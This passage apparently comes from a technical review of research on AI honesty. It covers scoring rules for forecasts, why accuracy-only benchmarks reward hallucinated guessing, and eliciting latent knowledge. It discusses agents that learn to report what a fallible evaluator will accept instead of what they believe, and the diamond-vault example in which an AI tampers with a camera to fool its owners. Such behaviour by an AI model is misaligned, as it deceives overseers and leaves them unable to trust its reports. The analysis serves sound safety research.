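The first term rewards the forecaster for moving its report towards what it will believe, and it is zero at a fixed point. The second term rewards the forecaster for making the outcome more predictable. At a fixed point, the second term is zero only if small changes in the forecast do not affect the outcome or if p is one half. The town with the watchful central bank has a fixed point close to one half, so the distortion there is slight. The highest-scoring report is 47.5 per cent, and the resulting probability of a run is 46.25 per cent.

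Other proper scoring rules have the same defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, and any forecast other than certainty, there is an environment in which this forecast is the only fixed point but another report scores higher. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability 1 no forecast other than certainty is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. They also prove that the inaccuracy of the best-scoring report is at most proportional to the influence of the forecast. In their simulations of a toy setting with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

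Better scoring rules help when there are only two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had shown that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecaster's influence is limited, suitable rules can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. This is impossible with three or more outcomes.

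Another remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several other arrangements lead to fixed points or come close to them, including prediction markets and repeated retraining on the outcomes that earlier forecasts produced. But a fixed point can still be bad, as a self-fulfilling forecast of 90 per cent would be for the bank. Ideally, Oesterheld and colleagues would want a very capable forecaster not to model its influence at all. Failing that, they suggest using one that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable fixed point.

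### Agents whose actions affect their environment

The problem extends beyond forecasts, because most agents change their surroundings when they act. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends Richens and Everitt's method to such agents. One of its examples is a self-driving car, which affects traffic and the behaviour of other drivers.

The extended method recovers the causes and probabilities of every relevant chance variable except those the decision directly affects, and the observer must know in advance which variables those are. When several agents act in the same environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the model and calculate the best policies for the others. The fuller paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), also applies the results to tasks in which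 an agent makes a sequence of decisions and sees only part of its environment.

The exception includes how depositors react to the forecast, which matters most in the bank example because it determines whether the forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Suppose the forecast affects how much money depositors withdraw, and withdrawals cause the run. The method then recovers how withdrawals lead to a run, but not how the forecast affects withdrawals.

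There is also a mismatch with the proof about honesty. In the shorter paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the agent is optimal, and they describe the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress. Friedl and colleagues need that extension, because their proof relies on errors that shrink in proportion to regret. (A footnote in their paper suggests that Ceriscioli and Mohan relax the assumption of domain dependence. The shorter paper keeps that assumption and drops the one about unmediated decisions.)

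Even a complete extension would not make honesty and truthfulness coincide in the second town. An AI with a perfect model of the depositors and the central bank would still have no honest answer, because of how its answer affects the outcome. Its answer could still be true by luck, since a run follows the forecast "run" 20 per cent of the time.

### Questions about things the agent has no concept of

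So far the agent has always had a variable for whatever the question was about. Suppose instead that a weather agent has no variable for sunshine, but does have one for the amount of radiation that reaches the ground. Its credences are 0.3 in low, 0.3 in medium and 0.4 in high radiation. To define an honest answer about sunshine, we first need a translation:

| Translation of "sunny" | Credence in "sunny" | Honest answer |
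|---|---|---|
| high radiation | 0.4 | "overcast" |
| medium or high radiation | 0.7 | "sunny" |

If the agent's training examples included only days with low or high radiation, both translations fit them perfectly. The agent's beliefs about the weather do not determine which translation is right.

This problem has arisen in the history of science. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley produced the gas we call oxygen, but he thought it was "dephlogisticated air", ordinary air without a substance called phlogiston. If we could ask him whether one of his jars contained oxygen, his honest answer would be yes if we translated "oxygen" as the gas that makes a candle burn more brightly, but he would have no belief to report if we translated it as a chemical element.

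One response is that the only honest answer to such questions is "I have no such concept", which Friedl and colleagues' agent cannot say. Another is to ask about something both sides understand. For example, developers could ask the radiation agent whether a sunshine recorder would mark its card, since the agent can predict marks without having a concept of sunshine. This works for anything an instrument could detect, but many latent facts have no such instrument.

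A third response uses the reconstructed model, whose variables Richens and Everitt's observer chooses in advance. If we define the agent's beliefs as this model, they will include sunshine whenever sunshine influences the score, whatever quantities the agent uses internally. But this works only for an agent that copes with every local change to sunshine, and an agent that thought only in terms of three radiation levels might well fail to do so. The theorem's capability condition may therefore exclude many of the agents for which the mismatch would be a problem. The theorem also does not cover the appearance of something entirely new because, as Richens and Everitt note, their interventions do not naturally represent changes to the set of variables.

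Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could draw on a framework by Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) in which agents may have different subjective models. With a separate model for each party, the formalism could describe developers who think in terms of sunshine and an agent that does not. Determining which of the agent's answers about sunshine are honest would still require a translation between the two models and a way to choose among translations that fit the same evidence.

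## Does rewarding correct answers make an agent honest?

Developers cannot reward honesty directly if they cannot see what an agent believes, but they can reward correct answers. Suppose for now that the evaluator, the person or mechanism that judges the answers during training, always knows the truth. A correct answer earns 1 point and any other answer earns 0. If the agent observes o and answers y, it expects a reward of

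1 · Pr^A(Y = y | o) + 0 · Pr^A(Y ≠ y | o) = Pr^A(Y = y | o)

The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the value in which it has the highest credence, which is the honest answer by definition. Friedl and colleagues conclude that rewarding true answers gives agents an incentive to be honest, even when their honest answers are sometimes false.

They illustrate this with the referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. An infallible video review checks his calls after the match, and he earns one point for each correct call. If 20 per cent of players are offside, a flag raises his credence that the player is offside to 0.96. He then expects 0.96 points for ruling offside and 0.04 for ruling onside. When the flag is mistaken, his honest call earns nothing, but it was still his best option given what he knew. The referee who wrongly suspects bribery also expects the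 most points from calling honestly. Unlike the theorem about when honesty and truthfulness coincide, this argument doesn't require Y to be knowable or the agent's model to be accurate.

It does require that the answer has no influence on the fact in question, as a forecast of a bank run might, and that the agent wants nothing except the reward. Suppose a correct call earns the referee b points, but disallowing a home goal costs him c points' worth of abuse from the crowd. If his credence in offside is p, he disallows the goal only if

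b · p − c > b · (1 − p), or equivalently b · (2p − 1) > c

At p = 0.96, the reward for a correct call needs to be only about 1.1 times the penalty from the abuse, but at p = 0.55 it needs to be more than ten times that penalty. A competing motive can therefore corrupt an agent's answers most easily when the agent is unsure.

### Can any reward elicit a best guess?

Another passage in the same paper seems to contradict this argument. Friedl and colleagues compare their problem with research on *elicitation*, which studies how to reward forecasters so that they reveal what they think. They cite *The mode functional is not elicitable* (Heinrich, 2014) as showing that no scoring rule elicits the mode, the most likely value and therefore the agent's best guess. If this applied to their agents, rewarding correct answers could not work as they claim.

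A scoring function assigns a score based on a forecast and the outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a scoring function *strictly consistent* for a quantity, such as the mean, if forecasters always expect a better score from reporting that quantity than from reporting anything else. A quantity is *elicitable* if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it.

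The earlier agent with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in 10, 20 and 30 °C shows how much depends on the scoring function:

| What the agent loses points for | Its best report | Quantity elicited |
|---|---|---|
| The square of its error | 18.5 °C | mean |
| The size of its error | 20 °C | median |
| Any error, however small | 10 °C | mode |

If the agent has to choose one of the three possible temperatures, it says "20" under both of the first two rules. So developers who reward it for getting close, which seems natural with temperatures, give it a reason to be dishonest in Friedl and colleagues' sense.

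Gneiting shows the danger of a mismatched score with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knows the process behind the prices reports the mean each day. She does best under squared error, but under absolute error she narrowly loses to a pessimist who forecasts 0.05 every day. When the absolute error is divided by the forecast, she loses to an optimist who always forecasts 5. Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either tell forecasters the scoring function in advance or ask for a specific quantity and use a score consistent for it.

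#### Why the negative result does not apply

Heinrich's article concerns real-valued quantities that have a probability density, such as an exact temperature. Rewarding only exact answers is useless for these, because every exact answer has probability zero. No other scoring function works either. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, explain that the original proof relies on densities with a high peak that contains very little probability.

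For example, suppose an agent spreads 99.9 per cent of its credence evenly between 0 and 20 °C and puts the rest in a spike at 25 °C, one thousandth of a degree wide. The density is about 0.05 per degree over the main range and 1 per degree in the spike, so the mode is at 25 °C. Moving the spike to 30 °C moves the mode by five degrees but shifts only a thousandth of the credence. A thinner spike of the same height holds less credence, so the shift can be as small as we like and hardly affect a score based on outcomes.

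Such spikes are unusual in practice, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler prove that the mode is still not elicitable when the density must be continuous and have a single peak. An almost flat density can peak slightly at x₁ or at x₂, and a consistent score must favour whichever point is the peak. As both densities approach the same flat one, the expected scores of the two forecasts must become equal. This holds on every interval that contains both points, and they use it to show that any two forecasts earn the same score for almost every outcome, which leaves forecasters no reason to report the mode.

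"Almost every" excludes exact hits. When a variable has finitely many values, exact hits have positive probability, and rewarding them is enough to elicit the mode. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler state that the 0–1 score does this for discrete distributions. Friedl and colleagues define their models with discrete variables, so Heinrich's result does not apply to their agents, and their remark about it is misleading in that context.

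Instead of rounding a continuous temperature, developers can reward any answer within a set tolerance. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that the best answer under a tolerance approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks to zero. But at any fixed tolerance, the agent may ignore a narrow spike. If answers within half a degree count as correct, the agent in the example expects about 0.05 points for saying "10" and 0.001 for saying "25". For most purposes, "10" is also the more useful answer.

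### Rewards that favour one answer

Suppose a correct "sun" earns 3 points, a correct "rain" earns 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in sun expects

- 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points for "sun"
- 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 points for "rain".

The agent says "sun" although it thinks rain is more than twice as likely. It will give the answer it considers less likely whenever its credence in sun is between one quarter and one half, even though it earns points only for correct answers.

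Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves that this problem affects every reward other than the 0–1 reward, apart from trivial variants. He assumes only that a wrong answer never costs less than the right one. A short argument shows why. Suppose the weather can be sun, rain or snow, and write r(a | w) for the reward for answer a in weather w. If the agent has a credence of one half each in sun and rain, the two answers must have the same expected reward, because the slightest change in credence decides which is the best guess. Therefore

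r(sun | sun) + r(sun | rain) = r(rain | sun) + r(rain | rain)

The two answers must also be equally good at a credence of one third in each of the three kinds of weather. This adds r(sun | snow) to the left side of the equation above and r(rain | snow) to the right, so both wrong answers must earn the same reward when it snows. Rearranging the original equation shows that the reward gap between the right and wrong answers must also be the same in sun as in rain.

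The trivial variants rescale the rewards or add a reward that depends only on the weather, such as a point for every answer given on a snowy day. Developers can also give larger rewards for questions about sunshine than for questions about temperature, because the agent only compares answers to the same question.

Users often don't want equal rewards for all correct answers. A missed storm usually does more harm than a false alarm, and Gneiting quotes a textbook passage expressing doubt that all errors are equally harmful in any application. A listener who knows the rewards can still learn something from a dishonest answer. If correct storm warnings earn nine times as much as correct all-clears, "storm" means that the agent's credence in a storm is at least 10 per cent. A listener who doesn't know this may mistake the warning for the agent's best guess.

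All-or-nothing grading can have a similar effect. If an agent earns a point only when its whole report on the sky and the wind is correct, it does best by reporting the most likely combination. This can be "sun and no wind" even when the agent thinks rain is more likely than sun. Splitting rain into light and heavy changed the best guess in the same way in the earlier example. This is a known property of the mode, and *The Bayesian Way* points out that the most likely combination need not contain the most likely value of each part.

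### Should "I don't know" earn anything?

Friedl and colleagues' reward depends on the agent having to name a value, as it has so far. The reward is 0 for a false value of Y and 1 for everything else, so an agent that was allowed to reply "I don't know" could get 1 every time by doing so.

Most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies grading that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both errors and "I don't know". Under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. A random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong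 dates in three attempts.

In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible invention can get a higher rating than an admission of ignorance.

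Suppose two models can each answer 70 per cent of the questions and would guess correctly on one in five of the rest. The model that answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 70 per cent and ranks below the model that guesses, which scores 76 per cent but gives false answers to the other 24 per cent.

A penalty for errors can reverse this ranking. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an error cost λ points and "I don't know" earn 0. If the agent's credence in its best guess is p, answering is worthwhile when

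p − λ · (1 − p) > 0, or equivalently λ < p / (1 − p)

Developers who want answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set

λ = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for t = 0.75, but by their formula a 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) With a penalty of 1 point, the cautious model in the example still scores 70 per cent, while the guessing model falls to 52 per cent (76 − 24).

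With the penalty, an agent that answers still does best by naming the value it considers most likely. Naming a value with credence p has an expected reward of (1 + λ)p − λ, which rises with p. Feigning ignorance when its credence is above t would also lower the agent's expected reward.

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, so that a single model can do best under every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. If the threshold is secret, a model that abstains more may do better under some thresholds and one that guesses more under others, so neither can be called better overall. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again argues that grading on accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing. It calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations, and suggests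 converting existing benchmarks to this form because specialised tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

This work judges confident guesses more harshly than Friedl and colleagues do. It would call the answer "10" at a credence of 0.40 overconfident if the agent could have expressed uncertainty. A stated threshold determines what such an answer communicates. Grading with t = 0 amounts to the instruction "make your best guess", so the listener knows that the answer may be little more than a guess. If the listener expects answers only above a confidence of 0.75, "10" is misleading and "I don't know" is the honest reply. Friedl and colleagues' definition would need such a threshold to cover that case.

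### Paying for probabilities

Under the 0–1 reward, an agent's answer shows which value it considers most likely, but not how sure it is. An agent with a credence of 0.51 in rain gives the same answer as one with a credence of 0.99. The proper scoring rules introduced earlier can elicit the credence itself.

The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which is the quadratic rule from the bank example on a different scale. If the agent reports a probability q of sun, its penalty is (1 − q)² if the sun shines and q² if it doesn't. With a credence of p, it expects a penalty of

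p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = (q − p)² + p · (1 − p)

The agent cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only if q = p. An agent with a credence of 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.3, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 0. The incentive is weak near the true credence, since a misreport of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty.

Asking for probabilities also offers a way to deal with unequal rewards. If a correct "sun" earns 3 points and a correct "rain" earns 1, developers can ask for the agent's credence in sun, work out which answer has the higher expected reward at that credence, and score the agent as if it had given that answer. At a credence of 0.3, that answer is "sun". The agent gains nothing by reporting a different credence, because this could only change the answer to one with a lower expected reward. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting,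 2018) shows that this method makes almost any scoring rule proper. The agent no longer has to say something it considers unlikely, but it also has no reason to distinguish a credence of 0.3 from 0.9, since both lead to "sun".

### From rewarding an agent to training one

All these results describe what an agent should say if it wants the reward on offer. *Mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions and markets, also takes what people want as given. Friedl and colleagues mention the Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth €100 to a bidder. If she bids €120 and a rival bids €110, she wins and overpays by €10. If she bids €80 and the rival bids €90, she misses a gain of €10. Bidding €100 avoids both mistakes, so her bid reveals what the painting is worth to her. This works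 only because the winner actually gets the painting.

Developers also want a trained system to answer questions honestly when no reward depends on the answer. Friedl and colleagues therefore describe the problem as shaping the agent's goals so that honesty generalises to situations without rewards. In a league with video review, the referee makes the same calls whether the reward has taught him to care about correct calls or he only wants the reward. If he moves to a league without video review, he will carry on as before if he cares about correct calls, but if he only wanted the reward, he no longer has a reason to resist the crowd.

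Unannounced checks could extend the incentive to answers the evaluator doesn't check. If the evaluator checks each answer with probability c and the agent can't tell which ones, its expected reward for answering y is c · Pr^A(Y = y | o). Giving its best guess is still optimal for any c above zero, although other motives can outweigh the incentive more easily when c is small. The method requires developers to keep rewarding the agent after training, and it fails if the agent can recognise questions that nobody will check.

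The one-line argument for honesty assumes that the agent uses its own model to work out which answer will earn the most reward. Training by trial and error instead reinforces whichever answers actually earn rewards. The agent that misjudges its thermometer is right on 30 per cent of noons if it answers honestly and on 70 per cent if it gives the opposite answers, so training will favour the opposite answers. Training could correct the agent's model, which would make the new answers honest, or it could leave the model unchanged and teach the agent to say the opposite of what it believes. Both results earn 0.7 points per question, so the reward for these answers does not favour either, although correcting the model is more likely to earn extra reward if the agent uses it for many other tasks. The model's accuracy therefore affects what training produces, even though the incentive argument does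 not require an accurate model.

Even the incentive can change during training, because the 0–1 reward is hard to optimise directly and developers often replace it with a smoother *surrogate*. Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues (2024), in *Trading Off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode*, study surrogates that represent each possible answer as a corner of a geometric shape. Suppose four kinds of weather are the corners of a square:

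| Weather | Corner | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| sun | (−1, −1) | 0.40 |
| rain | (1, −1) | 0.25 |
| snow | (1, 1) | 0.35 |
| fog | (−1, 1) | 0 |

If training minimises the squared distance to the correct corner, the best point to report is the average of the corners weighted by credence, here (0.2, −0.3). The nearest corner is rain, so the system answers "rain", the least likely of the three kinds of weather to which it gives any credence. Nueve and colleagues prove that with n possible answers and fewer than n − 1 dimensions, this kind of surrogate loss can even lead to an answer with probability zero. A system with a separate output for each answer avoids the problem, because its largest output belongs to the most likely answer.

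## What happens when the evaluator can be wrong?

Rewarding correct answers makes honesty an agent's best option if the evaluator always knows which answers are correct. In the weather example, the developers read the same instruments as the agent, so they don't always know whether it was sunny and can only compare the agent's answer with their own judgement. The agent earns points for matching that judgement, even when the judgement is wrong.

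*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name. The aim is to train an AI system to report what it knows about facts that its developers cannot observe. The forum LessWrong describes this as an open problem in AI safety, and Friedl and colleagues formalise it without claiming to solve it.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system then picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the picture accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*,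 which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

They worry that training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on every scene that people can judge correctly. If the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

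Friedl and colleagues call an agent an *evaluation simulator* if it gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct, regardless of what the agent itself believes. They use this term because the evaluator need not be human.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Not every error by the evaluator encourages dishonesty. Suppose its judgement about sun or rain flips at random with probability ε, whatever the weather and whatever the instruments show. An agent with credence p in sun expects

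- p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε points for "sun"
- (1 − p)(1 − ε) + pε points for "rain".

The first figure exceeds the second by (2p − 1)(1 − 2ε). If ε is below one half, this difference is positive exactly when p is above one half, so the agent still earns the most by reporting its best guess. The errors only weaken the incentive. At ε = 0.4, honesty has a fifth of the advantage it would have with an infallible evaluator, so a competing motive needs only a fifth of the strength to outweigh it.

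Now suppose the evaluator mistakes sun for rain 40 per cent of the time but never mistakes rain for sun. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in sun expects

- 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 points for "sun"
- 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 points for "rain".

The agent earns more by saying "rain", although it assigns sun more than twice the probability of rain. "Sun" is the better answer only if 0.6p > 1 − 0.6p, which requires a credence p above 5/6. Yet this evaluator is the more accurate of the two. If half of all noons are sunny, it is wrong on 20 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent for the one that flips at random.

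Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from systematic ones, which an agent can learn. The example shows that an agent doesn't need to predict individual mistakes. The agent doesn't know which sunny noons the evaluator will misjudge, only which way the errors tend to go.

Better information can make the agent honest again. If it sees the card from a perfect sunshine recorder and is certain that the sun was shining, it expects 0.6 points for "sun" and 0.4 for "rain". But better information can also let the agent predict when the evaluator will err. Suppose the evaluator judges from a photograph in which a hazy sunny noon looks overcast, and 2 per cent of noons are sunny but hazy, so the evaluator is right 98 per cent of the time. An agent that sees only the recorder's card does best by answering honestly. An agent that also sees the photograph can identify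 the hazy noons, when it earns a point for the false answer and nothing for the true one.

### When the evaluator's mistakes are learnable

To model this, Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the evaluator's judgement. The score U is 1 if the agent's answer D equals E, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, under some training distribution, there is a question about a variable Y and an observation o for which

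arg max_y Pr*(E = y | o) ≠ arg max_y Pr*(Y = y | o)

An evaluator meets this definition when the value it will most likely judge correct is not the value most likely to be true. The one-sided evaluator meets it, since after the agent's observation it will judge "rain" correct with probability 0.58, although the probability of sun is 0.7. The evaluator that flips at random doesn't meet it.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which they acknowledge is a generous assumption. The evaluator's learnable mistakes then arise because the agent observes something the evaluator does not, such as the recorder's card on a hazy noon. A real evaluator could also make these mistakes because its model is wrong.

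Their first result (Theorem 5.1, restated as Theorem 7.4) is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The proof has three steps:

1. After observing o, the agent expects Pr*(E = y | o) points for answering y. The best answer is therefore the evaluator's most likely judgement, y_E.
2. A robustly capable agent follows an optimal policy, so it answers y_E.
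3. A capable agent's best guess is the value most likely to be true, y*. Where the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, y_E differs from y*, so the agent's answer is not its best guess.

The first two steps concern only what the agent answers, but the third concerns what it believes. For the third step, Friedl and colleagues cite their theorem about when honesty and truthfulness coincide. That theorem requires Y to be knowable and the agent to have low regret under every mixture of local interventions, but they state neither condition in Theorem 5.1.

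The proof doesn't need knowability. By Richens and Everitt's first theorem, an agent that is optimal under all those shifts has the correct probabilities for the variables that influence its score. If Y is one of them, the agent's best guess is y* even when its observation leaves Y uncertain. (If the agent has a little regret, y* must also be clearly more likely than the alternatives.) Dropping knowability makes the theorem much more useful, because with a knowable yes-or-no question, the evaluator makes a learnable mistake only if it is wrong more often than right after some observation, a condition the one-sided evaluator would never meet.

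The theorem depends on the wide range of shifts, however. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them, and the training set may contain very few. Suppose a weather agent has trained only under normal conditions and believes that its evaluator is infallible. From the evaluator's judgements on hazy noons, it has concluded that the sky was overcast and that the recorder sometimes marks the card anyway. It never sees the sky, so nothing it observes contradicts this. It answers "overcast" on every hazy noon, gets the highest possible score, and believes what it says. This agent is optimal in training and honest, so the theorem fails if "robustly capable" refers only to the training distributions.

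A shift that made every noon sunny would expose the agent's error, because the agent would expect the evaluator to judge "sunny" every time and would lose a point whenever haze made the photograph look overcast. An agent that copes with all such shifts must know that haze misleads the evaluator, and the theorem holds for that agent. If the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, an agent that is merely optimal in training will give answers that are probably false, but it may have come to believe them, in which case finding out what it believes would not help.

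Even where the theorem holds, a "dishonest" agent can answer honestly almost every time, because a single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest by definition. The evaluation simulator, for example, gives its best guess on the 98 per cent of noons that the evaluator judges correctly. An honest agent would score only 2 points lower per 100 questions.

Christiano and colleagues had already observed informally that any human mistake favours the human simulator, but they consider such errors more manageable than the problem that remains with perfect data. If training favours honest reporters for some other reason, a few errors will not reverse this. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, training an AI critic to point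 out what the evaluator may have missed, and rechecking the examples that most influence the reporter.

### When the evaluator is perfect in training

Friedl and colleagues' second result (Theorem 5.2) concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training. Their example is an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. The training set contains only code that the engineer labels correctly, but the agent later has to classify code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

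| | Code in the training set | Code with a subtle fault |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent that can find the fault | the correct label | "incorrect" |
| Evaluation simulator | the correct label | "correct", as the engineer would say |

The theorem applies when the evaluator never errs on the training distributions S but errs on some distribution outside S. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between all agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

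The proof compares two goals. Under one, the agent scores a point for the answer most likely to be true given the observation, and under the other, for matching the evaluator's judgement.

1. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, its most likely judgement is always the value most likely to be true. The two goals therefore have the same optimal policies on S.
2. Take an agent that has a correct model of the environment and pursues the second goal everywhere. Its policies on S are optimal for both goals.
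3. The training strategy may produce any agent that is optimal on S, so it may produce this one.
4. Under the distribution where the evaluator errs, there is an observation after which its most likely judgement is y_E although y* is more likely to be true. The agent's model is correct, so its best guess is y*, but it answers y_E.

This proof only has to describe one possible agent, so we can specify that the agent has a correct model. The proof therefore doesn't rely on knowability or on Richens and Everitt's results, which makes it more secure than the proof of Theorem 5.1. It also applies to slightly imperfect evaluators, because the first step allows random errors that leave the most likely judgement unchanged.

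One step in Friedl and colleagues' proof needs repair. They derive the theorem from a general lemma about pairs of goals, which requires that pursuing the second goal lead to very poor results by the standard of the first. But they show only that the goals call for different answers after some observation, and if that observation is rare, the loss may be tiny. The conclusion about honesty still holds, because one dishonest answer is enough to establish it.

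#### Goal misgeneralisation

The lemma concerns *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent that was optimal in training remains capable under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. An example is a code checker that accurately predicts which faults the engineer will overlook, which takes capability but isn't what the developers wanted. A checker that labels difficult code at random is not an example, because it has lost its capability.

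The term fits the evaluation simulator only if the goal is what the developers *intended* to reward. They rewarded agreement with the engineer, and the simulator still agrees with the engineer on difficult code. If the goal is what they actually rewarded, then it is the honest agent that departs from it. Christiano and colleagues similarly remark that simulating the human is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels.

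This does not affect the proof, because the two goals have the same optimal policies in training. But it means developers cannot solve the problem by having the engineer label difficult code as well, because the engineer would make learnable mistakes and training would reward the simulator for reproducing them.

### What "indifferent" and "may" leave open

Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The main step in the proof is showing that the evaluation simulator has a perfect record. It then follows almost immediately that if training may produce any agent with a perfect record, it may produce the simulator.

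The theorem also doesn't give a probability of failure. It applies whether a strategy produces an evaluation simulator once in a million runs or almost every time. Friedl and colleagues call it an impossibility theorem because it rules out certainty of getting an honest agent, but a strategy could still have a good chance of producing one.

In their abstract, they claim more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. This does not follow, because a strategy that grades only behaviour need not be indifferent. Suppose developers start with an agent that is already honest and capable, and their algorithm changes an agent only if it loses points. This algorithm depends only on behaviour and returns the honest agent every time. These developers had no problem to solve, but the example shows that the result depends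 on the starting agent and the algorithm as well as the feedback.

Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others, even when the agents' records are equally good. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. It also cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some but not all of that model's errors. If honesty is simpler than simulating the evaluator, ordinary training might favour honesty.

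Christiano and colleagues see a reason to think that the direct translator is simpler. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator only has to find the relevant facts in a model that the predictor already has. However, as AI systems improve, the predictor's model may grow larger and stranger while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Translating the predictor's model could eventually be more complex than simulating a person, so a preference for simplicity might fail to favor the direct translator in the most capable systems.

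### Looking beyond behaviour

Reporters with the same training record can behave differently later, so Christiano and colleagues think developers probably need information about how a reporter arrives at its answers. One of their ideas uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates that a thief has taken the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show. An honest reporter can therefore use the earlier result, while a human simulator needs the predicted camera image. Penalising reporters that rely on late calculations should favour the honest one.

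They then describe a case that defeats this penalty. A thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is not yet settled. A reporter can now answer sooner by predicting what people will believe than by predicting whether the diamond will be safe.

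In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 56 of them. One prize-winning proposal describes a thief who hides the theft behind a screen showing a film of the diamond, raising the screen faster at each attempt. At the ninth attempt the camera just catches the movement, and at the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator's answer changes abruptly between these two attempts, although almost nothing in the room has changed. Developers could therefore penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. But this fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because a large change in the facts may then alter a sentence only by adding the word "not".

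Like Theorem 5.2, these counterexamples show that a strategy could fail, not that it probably will. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that still work for systems far more capable than people.

Their advice for someone who had to act now is less strict. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan that one or more of them flagged for tampering. If each of ten reporters independently had an even chance of being honest, the chance that all ten were simulators would be 1 in 1,024. But reporters trained by similar methods are unlikely to be independent, so the real risk could be much higher.

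### Two training methods from 2026

Harris and colleagues try to change which evaluator a simulator simulates. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator and its flaws. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any used in training. If the model has learned to match the described evaluator's judgments, and it expects an ideal evaluator to be right, then simulating that evaluator means giving its own best guess.

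Harris and colleagues asked a small language model whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. In training, rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a description of an evaluator that was not suggestible at all. The model accepted an average of 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without descriptions and 47.6 per cent for models trained with shuffled ones. The method worked in six of the nine training runs and failed in the other three.

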